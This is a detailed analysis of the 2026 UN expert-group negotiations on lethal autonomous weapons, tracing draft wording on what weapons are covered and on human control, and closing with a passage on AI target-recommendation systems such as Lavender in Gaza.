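This safeguard doesn't define "identify", but it rules out the reading that the ICRC feared. If people may set the parameters, the machine can't be required to invent its own profile. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that a few observers thought the safeguard inadequate when the Chair explained the change to them in January. They had some reason to worry, since "parameters" is a loose word and the sentence did not cover other kinds of human preparation,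 such as writing the software. The June 2026 draft also mentioned people who design or program the targets.

South Africa reopened the question in the final week by asking for the characterisation to cover weapons that can "positively identify" a target. It hoped the extra word would set a standard of reliability and help with accountability later. Norway agreed that weapons should identify targets reliably but saw that the proposal would instead exempt unreliable weapons from the rules. A drone that often mistook buses for tanks could not positively identify anything, so it would fall outside the characterisation, while a more accurate drone would have to follow the rules.

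### The exclusion for chosen targets

Until 2026 the drafts contained little about what would exclude a weapon from the category and much more about what would not. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) covers the March session at which delegations went through the December text. That month the Chair suggested excluding a weapon if the people behind the attack choose its "specific target or targets". By 5 June the exclusion also covered a "group of targets", and the draft final report of 7 July kept the June text.

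*Target Selection by AWS* (Sari 2026) quotes the opening sentence of this version, which covers weapons and "functionally integrated technological components that can identify, select, and engage a target". Subparagraph A now had two sentences. The first keeps a weapon in the category even if someone has designed, programmed or otherwise determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second excludes it when the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

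United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the arguments over these two sentences in unchecked speech-recognition transcripts, so individual words may be wrong. Brazil understood the exclusion to be for fire-and-forget missiles, which armies have used for decades. Norway said that some delegations also wanted to exclude close-in guns. Norway called the June text "a marked step back" and would have preferred the text to cover such weapons, since the rules on human control would require little of them anyway.

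The exclusion does not fit close-in guns well, because the crew switches the gun to automatic before it knows which missiles will come and so does not determine a specific target. Czechia asked the group not to automatically cover air defences or the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle. The second sentence does not clearly meet that request.

The ICRC was concerned that a government might read "group of targets" as a class, "such as tanks in general". An officer who told a munition to attack tanks would then have determined its group of targets, and the characterisation would exclude the munition even though it selected which tank to strike. Pakistan added that armies normally define groups by their characteristics. That reading would make the second sentence cancel the first, and the characterisation would cover very little.

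In August the Chair had suggested adding a word to make the phrase "specific target or specific group of targets". The ICRC, Switzerland, Austria and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets", so that people would have to choose each member. The Chair replied that this would make "group" pointless, because a group of individually chosen targets is just several specific targets. Mexico accepted this reasoning and proposed dropping the reference to groups. That would have been the clearest rule, but it would also have covered a missile fired at a column of tanks that nobody had singled out individually. Russia opposed moving "specific", and Türkiye would discuss changes only if the exclusion was kept in full.

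Norway was persuaded after talking to the Chair during a break. It told the group on 1 September that it now understood the exclusion to cover two situations. In the first, the operator has picked one highly individualised target, such as a vehicle with a known number plate. In the second, the operator has picked a collection whose members share an identity because they are together in space and time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". According to the United Nations transcript, three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be such a collection, even if the operator had chosen all three.

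### One machine or several?

An autonomous weapon can consist of several separate machines. A reconnaissance drone may find the target, a computer in a truck may select it, and a second drone may carry the warhead. The phrase "integrated combination" in the 2025 draft could suggest that all the parts had to be in one physical unit, so the December text changed it to "functionally integrated".

The new phrase satisfied Russia, Mexico and others who wanted to cover scattered systems, but other states objected. Israel feared that it would cover outside sources that merely supply information to a weapon, and wanted to include only a weapon's "integral" components. The United States said the phrase didn't work and proposed a longer one covering components whose integrated functions enable the system to do the three tasks. Britain complained that "functionally integrated" had no settled meaning.

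On the afternoon of 31 August the Chair replaced it with "operate together". Most delegations accepted this quickly, though the United Arab Emirates found the old wording more precise and Bangladesh thought it was unclear how the new wording would apply to networks. Pakistan agreed on the understanding that the new wording still covered components in separate units. If that understanding holds, a drone will stay in the category even if its target selection is moved to a server. It is less clear how much of the surrounding network the category also includes. Australia said that the text was not meant to capture decision-support systems that supply information to a LAWS, but the sentence does not explicitly exclude them.

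### Capability or purpose

The June draft covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage targets. India and Israel asked for "designed to", which is more common in weapons treaties. India said that its request was not a red line and distinguished the wording from "primarily designed to", a phrase in the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons that had led to disputes. China proposed the narrowest scope, covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons".

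China argued that a test of capability would cover the wrong machines. For example, an autonomous device meant to mark targets or light up a battlefield might kill somebody in extreme circumstances, and it would then count as a lethal autonomous weapon. The concern is fair for a flare, but China's wording would exclude far more. An autonomous drone built to destroy tanks is not designed primarily to kill people, although it will usually kill the crew. Neither is the Harpy, which is built to destroy radars. Norway objected that tests based on what a weapon was designed for would leave only anti-personnel weapons in the category, and that a weapon's intended purpose is hard to prove.

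The Chair would not add "designed to". He pointed out that the German 88-millimetre gun was built to shoot down aircraft but proved extremely effective against tanks. His revised text of 31 August still came closer to that wording by accident, because it dropped "can" and described components that "operate together to identify, select and engage a target with lethal force".

Ireland noted that "to" might imply an intention. Britain pointed out that a later subparagraph keeps a weapon in the category even when its use kills no one, which fits a system that "can" engage with lethal force better than one that operates "to" do so. Russia, the United States, Pakistan, Germany and Norway were among the states that wanted to restore "can". Israel and Greece preferred "to", and India liked the compromise as it stood. This was one of the few questions on which Russia and the United States both sided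 with the majority against a narrower text.

### How lethal must the force be?

The word "lethal" has been in the group's name from the start, and states have argued over it for a decade. In September 2025 Varella listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States among the states that wanted to keep it on the grounds that it is in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines, Switzerland and others saw no need for it. They pointed out that IHL does not sort weapons by lethality and protects civilians from injury as well as death. Stop Killer Robots also wants a future treaty to drop the word, since lethality is an effect of using a weapon and not a characteristic of the weapon.

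The Chair's solution was to keep "lethal" in the name but remove most of its effect. A draft from early that month explained the word as the capacity to kill a person. He later removed this explanation but kept the statement that a weapon remains in the category when someone uses it only to injure people or damage objects. That statement became subparagraph B.

Several governments wanted the text to specify lethality, in addition to the word "lethal" in the weapons' name. In the final week, Russia asked for the words "causing death to a person", while the United States, Israel, India and South Korea asked for "with lethal force". The Chair added "with lethal force" on 31 August and told Panama that he needed it to get consensus, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon.

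Panama asked what "lethal force" meant, and whether force would count as lethal if an autonomous weapon took off a civilian's leg and the civilian survived. Austria and Cuba also objected that IHL does not define the term. The Chair borrowed an explanation from criminal law, where lethal force is force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious injury. Pakistan gave the best answer to Panama's question when it said that the phrase has to describe the kind of force the system can apply, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a weapon was a LAWS until it had fired.

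Because the sentence includes "can", the phrase excludes much less than its opponents feared. A Harpy's warhead can kill people, so the Harpy is covered even if it only hits unstaffed radars. The phrase would exclude only weapons that can't ordinarily kill. Belgium mentioned cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons. A turret that selects people by itself and fires rubber bullets at them would be an arguable case.

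Switzerland proposed "force" alone as a compromise, and Brazil suggested "physical force", which would exclude jamming and perhaps cyber attacks. The United States said it could be open to dropping "lethal". Canada, Denmark, New Zealand and Norway liked or could accept the Swiss version. By the evening of 31 August, the Chair had reduced the choice to "lethal force" or "force", the second of which would clearly cover the rubber-bullet turret.

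### Must people also fix the time?

Brazil raised the most serious objection to the exclusion. An operator who fires a missile that reaches a vehicle within a minute knows roughly what will be around the vehicle when it strikes. A loitering munition sent to destroy the same vehicle might circle for hours or days, and by then the vehicle may have moved to a market or a hospital car park. The exclusion would still apply because the operator chose a specific target, even though the operator knows almost nothing about the attack that will follow. Brazil therefore wanted a weapon to be excluded only if people had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

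The Chair's revised text adopted a shorter version of this, "and the moment of engagement". The phrase added a second condition to the exclusion, which made the exclusion harder to satisfy and so kept more weapons in the category. Pakistan called it the most important improvement in the text for that reason, and Türkiye opposed it for the same reason. Nigeria and Belgium mistakenly feared that it would exclude more weapons.

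"Moment" was nevertheless a bad choice because, as Singapore explained, nobody who fires a missile or torpedo at a moving target can say exactly when it will hit. Britain made the same point about mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided munitions. China said that weapons activated "passively", by something that happens to them after the user has left, have existed since the First World War. Their operators can't know the moment of engagement in advance, so in China's view the addition would bring in many weapons that are not autonomous. China would accept the moment as something users "may" consider, depending on the operational context, but not as a condition.

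Delegations proposed several replacements. The table applies each one to a munition that spends up to twelve hours searching for one chosen vehicle. The entries in the last column are inferences from the wording, and a government could dispute most of them.

| Condition added to the exclusion | Who favoured it | Is the munition covered? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Israel, Türkiye | No, because a person chose the vehicle |
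| The moment of engagement | Pakistan | Yes, because nobody fixed the moment |
| The timing of the attack | United States, Japan | Probably not, if setting a twelve-hour limit is enough |
| The circumstances of engagement | Britain, Brazil, France, Norway, Ukraine | Yes, unless the user can determine what will surround the vehicle |
| Taking into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack | Singapore, South Korea | No, if the user thought about them beforehand |

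Singapore defended its softer wording by pointing out that an operator can't "determine" the weather or what an enemy does. Brazil replied that the softer wording would defeat the purpose of the addition. Almost any officer could claim to have taken the anticipated circumstances into account, even one who released a munition for two days. India suggested leaving the matter to the paragraphs on limiting an operation's area and duration, but those paragraphs apply only to LAWS, so they would not cover a munition that the exclusion had already removed from that category.

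### What the Chair put on record

UNODA (2026) lists another draft of the whole report, dated 3 September, and then the final report. On the afternoon of 4 September, before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch put the text on a screen and recorded how the group understood paragraph 25. The United Nations transcript contains his explanation but not the full text, because he didn't read it aloud. The meeting then broke off and delegates went to another room to finish the report.

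His first understanding settles the dispute over purpose. The paragraph now uses "is capable of", which he said "govern the whole of what follows, including the manner of engagement". A weapon's intended purpose and main function are irrelevant, and the group had considered proposals based on them but adopted none. A drone sold for hunting tanks is therefore covered if it has the capability, regardless of what its sales material says about people.

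His second understanding is that a "specific group of targets" means a group the personnel themselves have determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". A category or class within which the system decides what to attack is not a specific group, so the weapon remains covered. The ICRC and Pakistan had asked for this interpretation, although the text does not use their preferred wording.

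The transcript does not show whether the final sentence has "lethal force" or "force". The Chair's reference to "the manner of engagement" suggests that one of them was kept. The choice between them affects few weapons, because the test is capability in either case. The transcript also does not show which condition about timing or circumstances, if any, the exclusion contains, and that difference affects a great many weapons.

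| Version | Functions | Wording that decides what is covered |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Select, engage | A weapon system, "after activation" |
| Early September 2025 | Select, engage | An "integrated combination" of weapons and components |
| 18 December 2025 | Identify, select, engage | "Functionally integrated"; a weapon stays in if people set the target's parameters |
| 5 June 2026, repeated in the July draft report | Identify, select, engage | A weapon is out if personnel determine the specific target or group of targets |
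| 31 August 2026 | Identify, select, engage "with lethal force" | Components "operate together to" do this; a weapon is out only if personnel also determine the moment of engagement |
| 4 September 2026, as the Chair explained it | Identify, select, engage | "Is capable of"; a class of targets is not a "specific group" |

The paragraph's opening sentence concerns what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on what people did before a particular attack. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to the group, had raised this problem six years earlier with the example of a tank-hunting missile that is semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how its operator uses it.

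Under paragraph 25, such a missile always has the necessary capability but only sometimes meets the exclusion. The most sensible reading is that the exclusion applies attack by attack. The army would then have to test and review the missile as a LAWS, since nobody has chosen a target at that stage, but the rules on use would not apply when it fired at a chosen tank. However, the exclusion refers to a "system", so a government might argue that a missile it intends to fire only at chosen targets is never a LAWS.

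The Chair later told a preparatory meeting for the November conference that the characterisation "ensures a common understanding of what we are addressing", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This is true of the central cases but not of all cases, because subparagraph C lets states later modify the characterisation and include or exclude particular types of weapon. Türkiye called the paragraph merely "descriptive" before joining the consensus.

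### Four cases

Suppose an officer sees a column of tanks on a road and fires a missile at it. The column is a particular formation that the officer has identified, so the missile falls outside paragraph 25 for this attack, even if its software decides which tank to hit. The Pentagon's directive leads to the same result.

The answer is less certain if the officer sends a slow munition that arrives an hour later. By then, refugees may be on the road, or the column may have split up. Norway's reading depends on the tanks being together in space and time, but it's unclear from the text whether they must still be together when the munition strikes. If the adopted exclusion requires people to determine the circumstances as well, it probably doesn't cover the munition in this attack.

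A munition programmed to find and attack tanks is covered because the officer sets the category and the software decides which tank to attack. This case worried Pakistan most, and the Chair's second understanding addresses it directly. The V2U is covered for the same reason if it selects targets the way Bondar believes it does.

Even here, an officer who wanted to avoid the rules could say that he had determined the group of targets himself. For example, a scout might report six tanks in a wood, and the officer might set the munition to attack tanks there. He means those six, but the munition will attack whatever fits its profile, including a seventh tank or a tractor that it misidentifies as a tank. The rules should cover the munition because its software selects which objects to strike.

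The third case is a munition sent after three chosen vehicles in different places. Norway would include it, because scattered targets do not form a group. The result is odd, because an officer who picks out three vehicles individually has chosen more carefully than one who fires at a convoy without looking at each tank, yet only the careful officer's weapon is covered. The Chair's explanation on 4 September referred to a grouping that the personnel have determined and did not mention distance, so three vehicles on an officer's list could qualify. An army could also treat the mission as three attacks, each with one specific target. Mexico's wording, "specific target or targets", would have clearly excluded the munition, but either answer is defensible under the wording the group kept.

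A naval mine is harder still to classify. The people who lay it choose the place and the trigger, and a ship that arrives months later sets it off. Some mines compare a ship's sound and magnetic field with a stored profile. The wording alone covers such a mine, because it can identify a type of ship, select one and engage it, and its users have not determined any specific ship. An older contact mine explodes against any hull that touches it, so it is doubtful whether it identifies anything. Because a weapon must be capable of all three functions to be covered, the contact mine may fall outside, even though it is less discriminating.

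China's point about passively activated weapons does not change this result. A mine does not qualify for the exclusion, whatever the timing, because no one has chosen the ship. The point is a good objection to a timing condition for torpedoes and missiles, which would otherwise qualify because a person has chosen the target. China also argued more broadly that the group should deal with emerging technologies and leave aside old weapons that international law already regulates, but the opening sentence contains no exception for old weapons. States that want one for mines would have to negotiate it later under subparagraph C. The ICRC, which counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, has asked states not to reduce the paragraph's scope.

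## How did states draft the human control clause?

Paragraph 25 determines which weapons the GGE's report covers, and the human control clause sets out what people must do with them. In December 2025 the draft clause called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". When states adopted the report in September 2026, the standard was "control and human judgement". Delegations argued for much of the final week about the order of the words and the practical measures attached to them.

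The clause moved in almost every draft, so a paragraph number means little without a date.

| Version | Place in the text | Standard | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2024 | Among the prohibitions | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement" | – |
| 18 December 2025 | Box III, paragraphs 6 and 7 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Five |
| 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 36 | "Human judgement and control" | Four |
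| Chair's suggestions, debated on 1 September 2026 | Paragraphs 35 to 38 | "Control and human judgement" | Four |
| 3 September 2026 | Paragraphs 34 to 37 | "Control and human judgement" | The same four, one of them split in two |
| 4 September 2026, shortly before adoption | Measures in paragraph 36 | "Control and human judgement" | Still include the one on changes of mission |

### From a ban to a duty

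The November 2024 draft made human control a condition for using a weapon at all. According to Digital Watch, its provisions included a ban on employing LAWS that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". That draft also put "control" before "judgement", but it placed "human" before both nouns. "Context-appropriate" allowed the kind of control to vary with the circumstances.

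By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS draft no longer included the ban. It stated instead that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to keep the use and effects of LAWS within international law, and that states "should" ensure it through five measures. Because this was only a recommendation, an army that ignored it would have broken the law only if it broke some other rule.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the Chair had also moved the clause from the box on existing IHL to the box on obligations specific to LAWS. This was awkward for governments that believe existing law is enough, because the new position implied that human control was an addition to it.

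The phrase was still vague. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Article 36 had defended it in mid-2025, arguing that the draft spelled out what the phrase should mean instead of imposing it as a blanket obligation. If Article 36 was right, most of the substance is in the measures.

### The five measures of December 2025

Under Measure A, an officer with proper authority in the chain of command should be responsible for the weapon and answer to a superior. A human should assess the legal obligations, especially the effects of letting a machine identify, select and engage targets, and should give "due regard" to ethics. A militia that handed out loitering munitions with nobody in charge would not meet this measure.

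Under measure B, the people responsible should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They can do this by limiting which types of target it may engage, where and for how long it may operate, and how many engagements it may carry out on its own. The draft contains no figures, so a government could set the time limit at ten minutes or ten days.

By 1 September the draft no longer included a limit on the number of engagements. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of the operation" covered the limit, but still wanted it spelled out. Norway argued that a weapon's results are more likely to match what the commander intended if it must get new authorisation after a set number of strikes. The ICRC and Nigeria also asked for the limit back. Two days later the Chair said one of the measures, apparently this one,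 essentially followed the group's 2023 report, which had limited the targets, duration and scope of operations. The draft therefore probably still left out the number of engagements.

Measure C prevents a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. If an officer sends a munition to destroy radars on a ridge and it finds none, it may not attack trucks in the valley instead. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. Under that version, the munition could attack the trucks without having been sent to do so, as long as the attack was lawful.

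Under Measure D, somebody should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", the measure did not require anyone to be able to call off an attack, and a weapon with a timer and no off switch would comply. Even a battery that runs down might be enough, since the CCW's amended protocol on mines defines self-deactivation as the exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery.

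Measure E would have confined LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". IHL already forbids attacks on civilian objects, so the second limit adds little unless "military objects" is narrower than the usual legal term, "military objectives". An ordinary house can be a military objective while soldiers are firing from it. The ICRC reads measure E as a restriction to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

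Its example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. The bus is a military objective only while it carries them, but it looks the same to a sensor whether or not they are aboard. This problem does not arise with a tank, which is a military objective even when parked. The restriction would have hampered armies that fight insurgents, who often drive ordinary pickup trucks. These armies could still have attacked the trucks, but only with weapons whose operators had chosen the target.

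By July 2026 the restriction had disappeared. The ICRC proposed restoring it as paragraph 36(b) bis, and on 1 September asked again for the measure on types of target to include it. The Chair did not mention it when he went through his changes two days later, and there is no sign in the later record that it returned. This may be the most serious loss for civilians, because an army can comply with a limit on "types of targets" by choosing "trucks" as the type.

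### Why the order of the words mattered

"Human" describes both nouns in "human judgement and control" but only "judgement" in "control and human judgement", so under the second wording, something other than a person might exercise the control.

Israel supported the change for a different reason. It told the group that presenting human judgement and control as a single concept encouraged people to infer a duty of "ongoing human control" over the weapon while it operates. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgement earlier, when they design the system, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it.

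Britain's case was more about the wording. It argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army uses to comply with international humanitarian law. A software boundary, for example, can keep a drone inside its search area without anyone watching. The essential requirement, in Britain's view, was that human judgement be used to apply the law.

Pakistan replied that people set such boundaries by limiting the area and duration, choosing the target profile and keeping the ability to switch the weapon off, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". It warned that without the word "human", a government might claim that a machine could control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) also asked for "human" to apply to both words. Norway, which regarded even the old phrase as "a major concession", was very sceptical of reversing it. It said the focus on human control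 was essential because autonomous technology already lets armies hand over more and more of what people used to do.

Britain and Pakistan are describing the same facts when the boundary is fixed, but they would disagree about software that supervises other software. One example is a program that watches a drone's camera feed and cancels a strike when it estimates that the number of people nearby exceeds a threshold it learned by itself. Britain's broader idea of control might include this program, while Pakistan's would include it only if a person had decided what the program should do.

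Pakistan also argued that judgement should come first because it determines what IHL requires, and control then puts the decision into effect. The African group had made much the same argument. Japan agreed with the African group about this sequence but still backed the new word order.

The Chair's next sentence fixed much of this problem by stating that human beings exercise the control, "directly or indirectly", and Greece accepted the new order for this reason. According to the United Nations transcript, Stop Killer Robots also saw the draft of 3 September as recognising that humans exercise the control. As long as that sentence remains, a government would find it hard to argue that software alone can meet the standard. The word "indirectly" is a bigger problem. Nigeria and Bangladesh both worried that it would permit human involvement in name only.

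### Must control last throughout the attack?

The second half of the same sentence allowed indirect control "provided they determine" that the use will comply with IHL, given the attack's anticipated effects. Pakistan objected that this let a prior decision substitute for control. A commander who concluded in good faith that an attack would be lawful could satisfy the clause even if he could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

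Israel wanted to remove the determination because it might require a human to decide about each use. It said that IHL contains no such requirement and that the paragraph should focus on whether the use is lawful. Britain agreed with Israel on word order but disagreed about the law. It pointed to Additional Protocol I, which requires judgements about expected effects and military advantage, and saw measures of control as the way to make those judgements. Under Israel's wording, an army could comply through safeguards built into the weapon years earlier, without anyone considering the particular attack.

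Ireland proposed replacing the second half. Its text made clear that constant direct control was unnecessary, but required people to make the judgements needed to comply with IHL and to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Norway proposed an amendment that explicitly mentioned reassessment when circumstances change. Pakistan could accept either version.

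Singapore thought Ireland's version was impossible to apply. It argued that air defences face threats that arrive within seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene meaningfully, and that control throughout an operation seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. Singapore also wanted to keep the word "anticipated" before "effects", because the test under IHL is what an attacker could expect, not perfect prediction.

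Norway answered that the proposal would not require constant control. It said that when the law calls for a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon then. A warship's crew can't consider each incoming missile, but it can switch off the ship's close-in gun when an airliner approaches. Singapore's objection rules out requiring people to approve every shot, but it is a much weaker argument against requiring that they be able to stop the weapon firing.

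The hard case for Ireland's text is a weapon that nobody can contact after launch. Suppose a munition without a radio link searches a road for two hours, and after twenty minutes its commander learns that refugees have turned onto the road. He satisfied the Chair's wording by judging the attack lawful before launch, but he would breach Ireland's because he can't act on his new judgement.

The ICRC's position falls between these two. It repeated its view that IHL requires control over a weapon's effects in each attack, not constant control of the weapon. In the valley, whether the attack was legal would depend on whether the commander had set limits tight enough to keep its effects lawful if traffic changed. Two hours on a public road would probably be too long, but ten minutes on a closed military road might be acceptable. The ICRC still shared New Zealand's concern that the clause should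 cover carrying out the judgement as well as making it.

The United States had suggested that people give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but argued that a difference remained, because taking care is a standard of conduct while capacity is an ability to act.

On the evening of 2 September the Chair held an informal discussion of the clause, open only to parties to the treaty. The next morning he reported that many found the result acceptable but some did not, according to the United Nations transcript. Pakistan singled out paragraph 35, which now contained the clause, as still needing work. This suggests that the capacity requirement had not been kept in full, though the evidence is limited. After the session the Chair told diplomats only that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgement.

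### Minimum or menu?

States also disagreed about whether an army must apply every measure. The ICRC considered the measures a minimum and held that each one applies to every autonomous weapon, though the details might vary from attack to attack. It pointed out that the measures contain no thresholds, reflect existing military practice, and in two cases require only that users "can" do something.

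Israel regarded the listed measures as practical tools and wanted the list introduced with the words "can include, where appropriate, the following". Canada also did not accept that the measures were cumulative obligations. On this reading, an army expecting heavy jamming might rely on a small search area and make no provision for deactivation.

Norway called the Chair's sentence introducing the list of measures "quite clever" because it made them neither mandatory nor optional. Pakistan would have preferred an obligation but accepted the ambiguity because it at least kept the list from being optional. Such wording helps states reach consensus but is much less useful to an officer who needs to know whether a munition must have a timer.

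On 3 September the wording shifted towards making the list optional. Stop Killer Robots warned that governments could now treat the list as an "optional menu", and objected to the words "as feasible" in the new paragraph on context. Sri Lanka feared that an army in intense combat might use these words to excuse having no human monitoring. IHL's rule on precautions also uses "feasible", but the disputed paragraph was about the factors people should consider when they exercise control, and considering a factor is usually feasible.

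### What the last drafts lost

The final meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, though the report is dated 4 September. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

| Safeguard | December 2025 | July to 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
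|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not named | Included | Removed |
| Explainability | Not named | In the July draft, cut on 3 September | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard", in measure A | Still in the text on 1 September | Removed |
| Applying the rules in design and development | Required | Still in the text on 2 September | Removed |
| Military objectives by nature | "Military objects", in measure E | Removed by July | No sign of return |
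| Number of engagements | In measure B | Removed by 1 September | No sign of return |
| Refraining from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | Required, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Cut on 3 September | Removed |

Some of the wording did not weaken steadily from draft to draft. The December draft required people to understand the capabilities and limitations of LAWS, but it did not mention predictability or explainability, which were both in paragraph 39(c) of the July draft. In its list of losses, Human Rights Watch is therefore comparing the adopted report with the summer drafts, which were stronger on this point than the December draft.

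A weapon is predictable if people can anticipate how it will behave, explainable if they can say why it behaved as it did, and traceable if records allow investigators to reconstruct what happened. On 2 September Britain argued that none of these terms has a distinct legal meaning and that traceability largely overlaps with explainability, so the text could drop traceability and keep explainability. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia and Singapore asked for a qualifier such as "adequately", and Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense". The next morning the Chair kept traceability and removed explainability.

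States dropped the other three before adoption. The remaining requirement, in the Chair's summary, is that people can understand how LAWS will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This keeps much of predictability but does little for traceability, because a commander can understand a weapon before launch even if it records nothing. Under the text, investigators would have no right to expect a log after a mistaken strike.

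Removing the mention of design and development matters most to engineers and procurement officials, because an off switch or a limit on mission changes is much easier to build in than to add later. But the report still includes legal reviews and measures for different stages of a weapon's life, so some duties before use remain.

The Chair said the paragraph on manufacture and transfer was cut because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already have. He left the matter for future negotiations, and Germany stated for the record that it still considers manufacture and transfer an integral part of those talks.

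Another paragraph may have been cut between 3 and 4 September. The legal reviews moved from paragraph 38 to paragraph 37, so an earlier paragraph must have been removed or merged with another, though the transcripts don't show which. The United States had objected to paragraphs 32 and 33 and complained that they overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs. The July version of paragraph 32 banned the use of LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and the ICRC had called that ban essential.

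### Which law does the clause refer to?

Human Rights Watch also concluded that the scope had narrowed from all international law to "only international humanitarian law". But when the Chair presented the report to the preparatory meeting for the November conference, he spoke of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript.

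The drafting history supports the Chair. On 1 September his text referred to applicable international law, "in particular IHL". Israel asked that it refer only to IHL. The United States proposed referring to the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict, and Britain noted that this matched the preamble of the CCW. Two days later the Chair adopted the American wording instead of Israel's in the paragraph on lawful use, bringing it into line with the preamble. He then changed the control clause to match that paragraph.

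Human Rights Watch is right that the scope shrank, but the control clause still covers more than IHL. The difference could matter in occupied territory. If a checkpoint turret there selects people by itself, human rights law may limit its use of force much more tightly than IHL does. Norway said the American wording would include human rights law wherever that law applies in armed conflict. A government that denies human rights law applies in armed conflict could read the same wording as covering little beyond IHL. Pakistan objected that any such limit leaves out obligations that arise before an attack, including some that concern state responsibility.

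### What does the clause add to existing law?

On the afternoon before adoption, Türkiye said for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. It understood "must" throughout the text to reflect obligations that each state already has. It also repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, according to the United Nations transcript.

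No one replied to Türkiye's statement before the Chair suspended the meeting. Because of the statement, no one can cite Türkiye's consent as evidence that it accepted a new rule. But the lack of objection doesn't make the statement a shared understanding, and the Chair did not present it as one, although he had presented his own explanation of paragraph 25 that way. The following week, Russia similarly said that human control is important but that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves.

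The ICRC also denies that control over effects is a new standard, and derives it from existing rules that require users to be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. Türkiye and the ICRC therefore agree that this part of the clause restates the law, but the ICRC thinks the law already requires a great deal. A state could quote the clause in support of either view.

The report is not a treaty, so the clause is not binding by itself, but it is evidence of what governments will accept. The 2019 principles left the form of human involvement almost entirely open. Governments have now agreed by consensus that lawful use of these weapons needs both control and human judgement, and have listed ways to achieve them. A lawyer reviewing a new drone can ask about its search area and how it can be deactivated, and cite a text that Russia, China and the United States did not block.

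Most of the surviving measures describe what a careful commander would do anyway, but the one on changes of mission goes further. General IHL has no rule about how a weapon may alter its own settings, only rules about the attacks that result, so Israel wanted to forbid only changes that violate IHL. Türkiye recorded a narrow reading of this measure as well, under which it allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is harmless if self-protection means dodging a missile, but if it means firing back, a drone sent to destroy radars could attack the people shooting at it, whom its operator would never have chosen as targets.

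## Do the rules cover AI that only recommends targets?

The GGE's September 2026 report applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage targets by themselves. If software proposes a target and an officer approves it, the officer has, at least formally, selected the target, and an ordinary weapon carries out the strike. The report's measures on target types, area, duration and deactivation therefore don't apply, whether the officer studied the evidence for an hour or approved the target in five seconds.

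A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. It may score people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, look for rocket launchers in satellite images, or suggest which bomb to use. The gap is only in the new text, because IHL still governs the strikes that follow, and whoever approves a strike must do everything feasible to verify the target.

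Two older tests would have narrowed this gap. *Losing Humanity* in 2012 counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its supervisor could hardly intervene, and experts convened by SIPRI and the ICRC took much the same view of a weapon whose operator approves its suggestions without real scrutiny. But both tests were for weapons, and a list of names on an analyst's screen isn't a weapon, even if a pilot later bombs the homes of the people on it.

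### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Six Israeli intelligence officers described an AI-generated list of potential targets in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation of the first months of the war in Gaza. By their account, a program called Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, and at its peak the list held 37,000 people.

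The officers said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names and found that 90% had some affiliation with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and a separate estimate of civilian harm followed. Lavender's known mistakes included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone. Confirming the target's sex would not catch any of these mistakes when the person was a man.

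The 90% accuracy figure is also limited, because it came from one sample and the threshold changed afterwards. One officer recalled that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it didn't have enough targets, and that a broad definition of "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers and police. The error rate on those days was probably above 10%.

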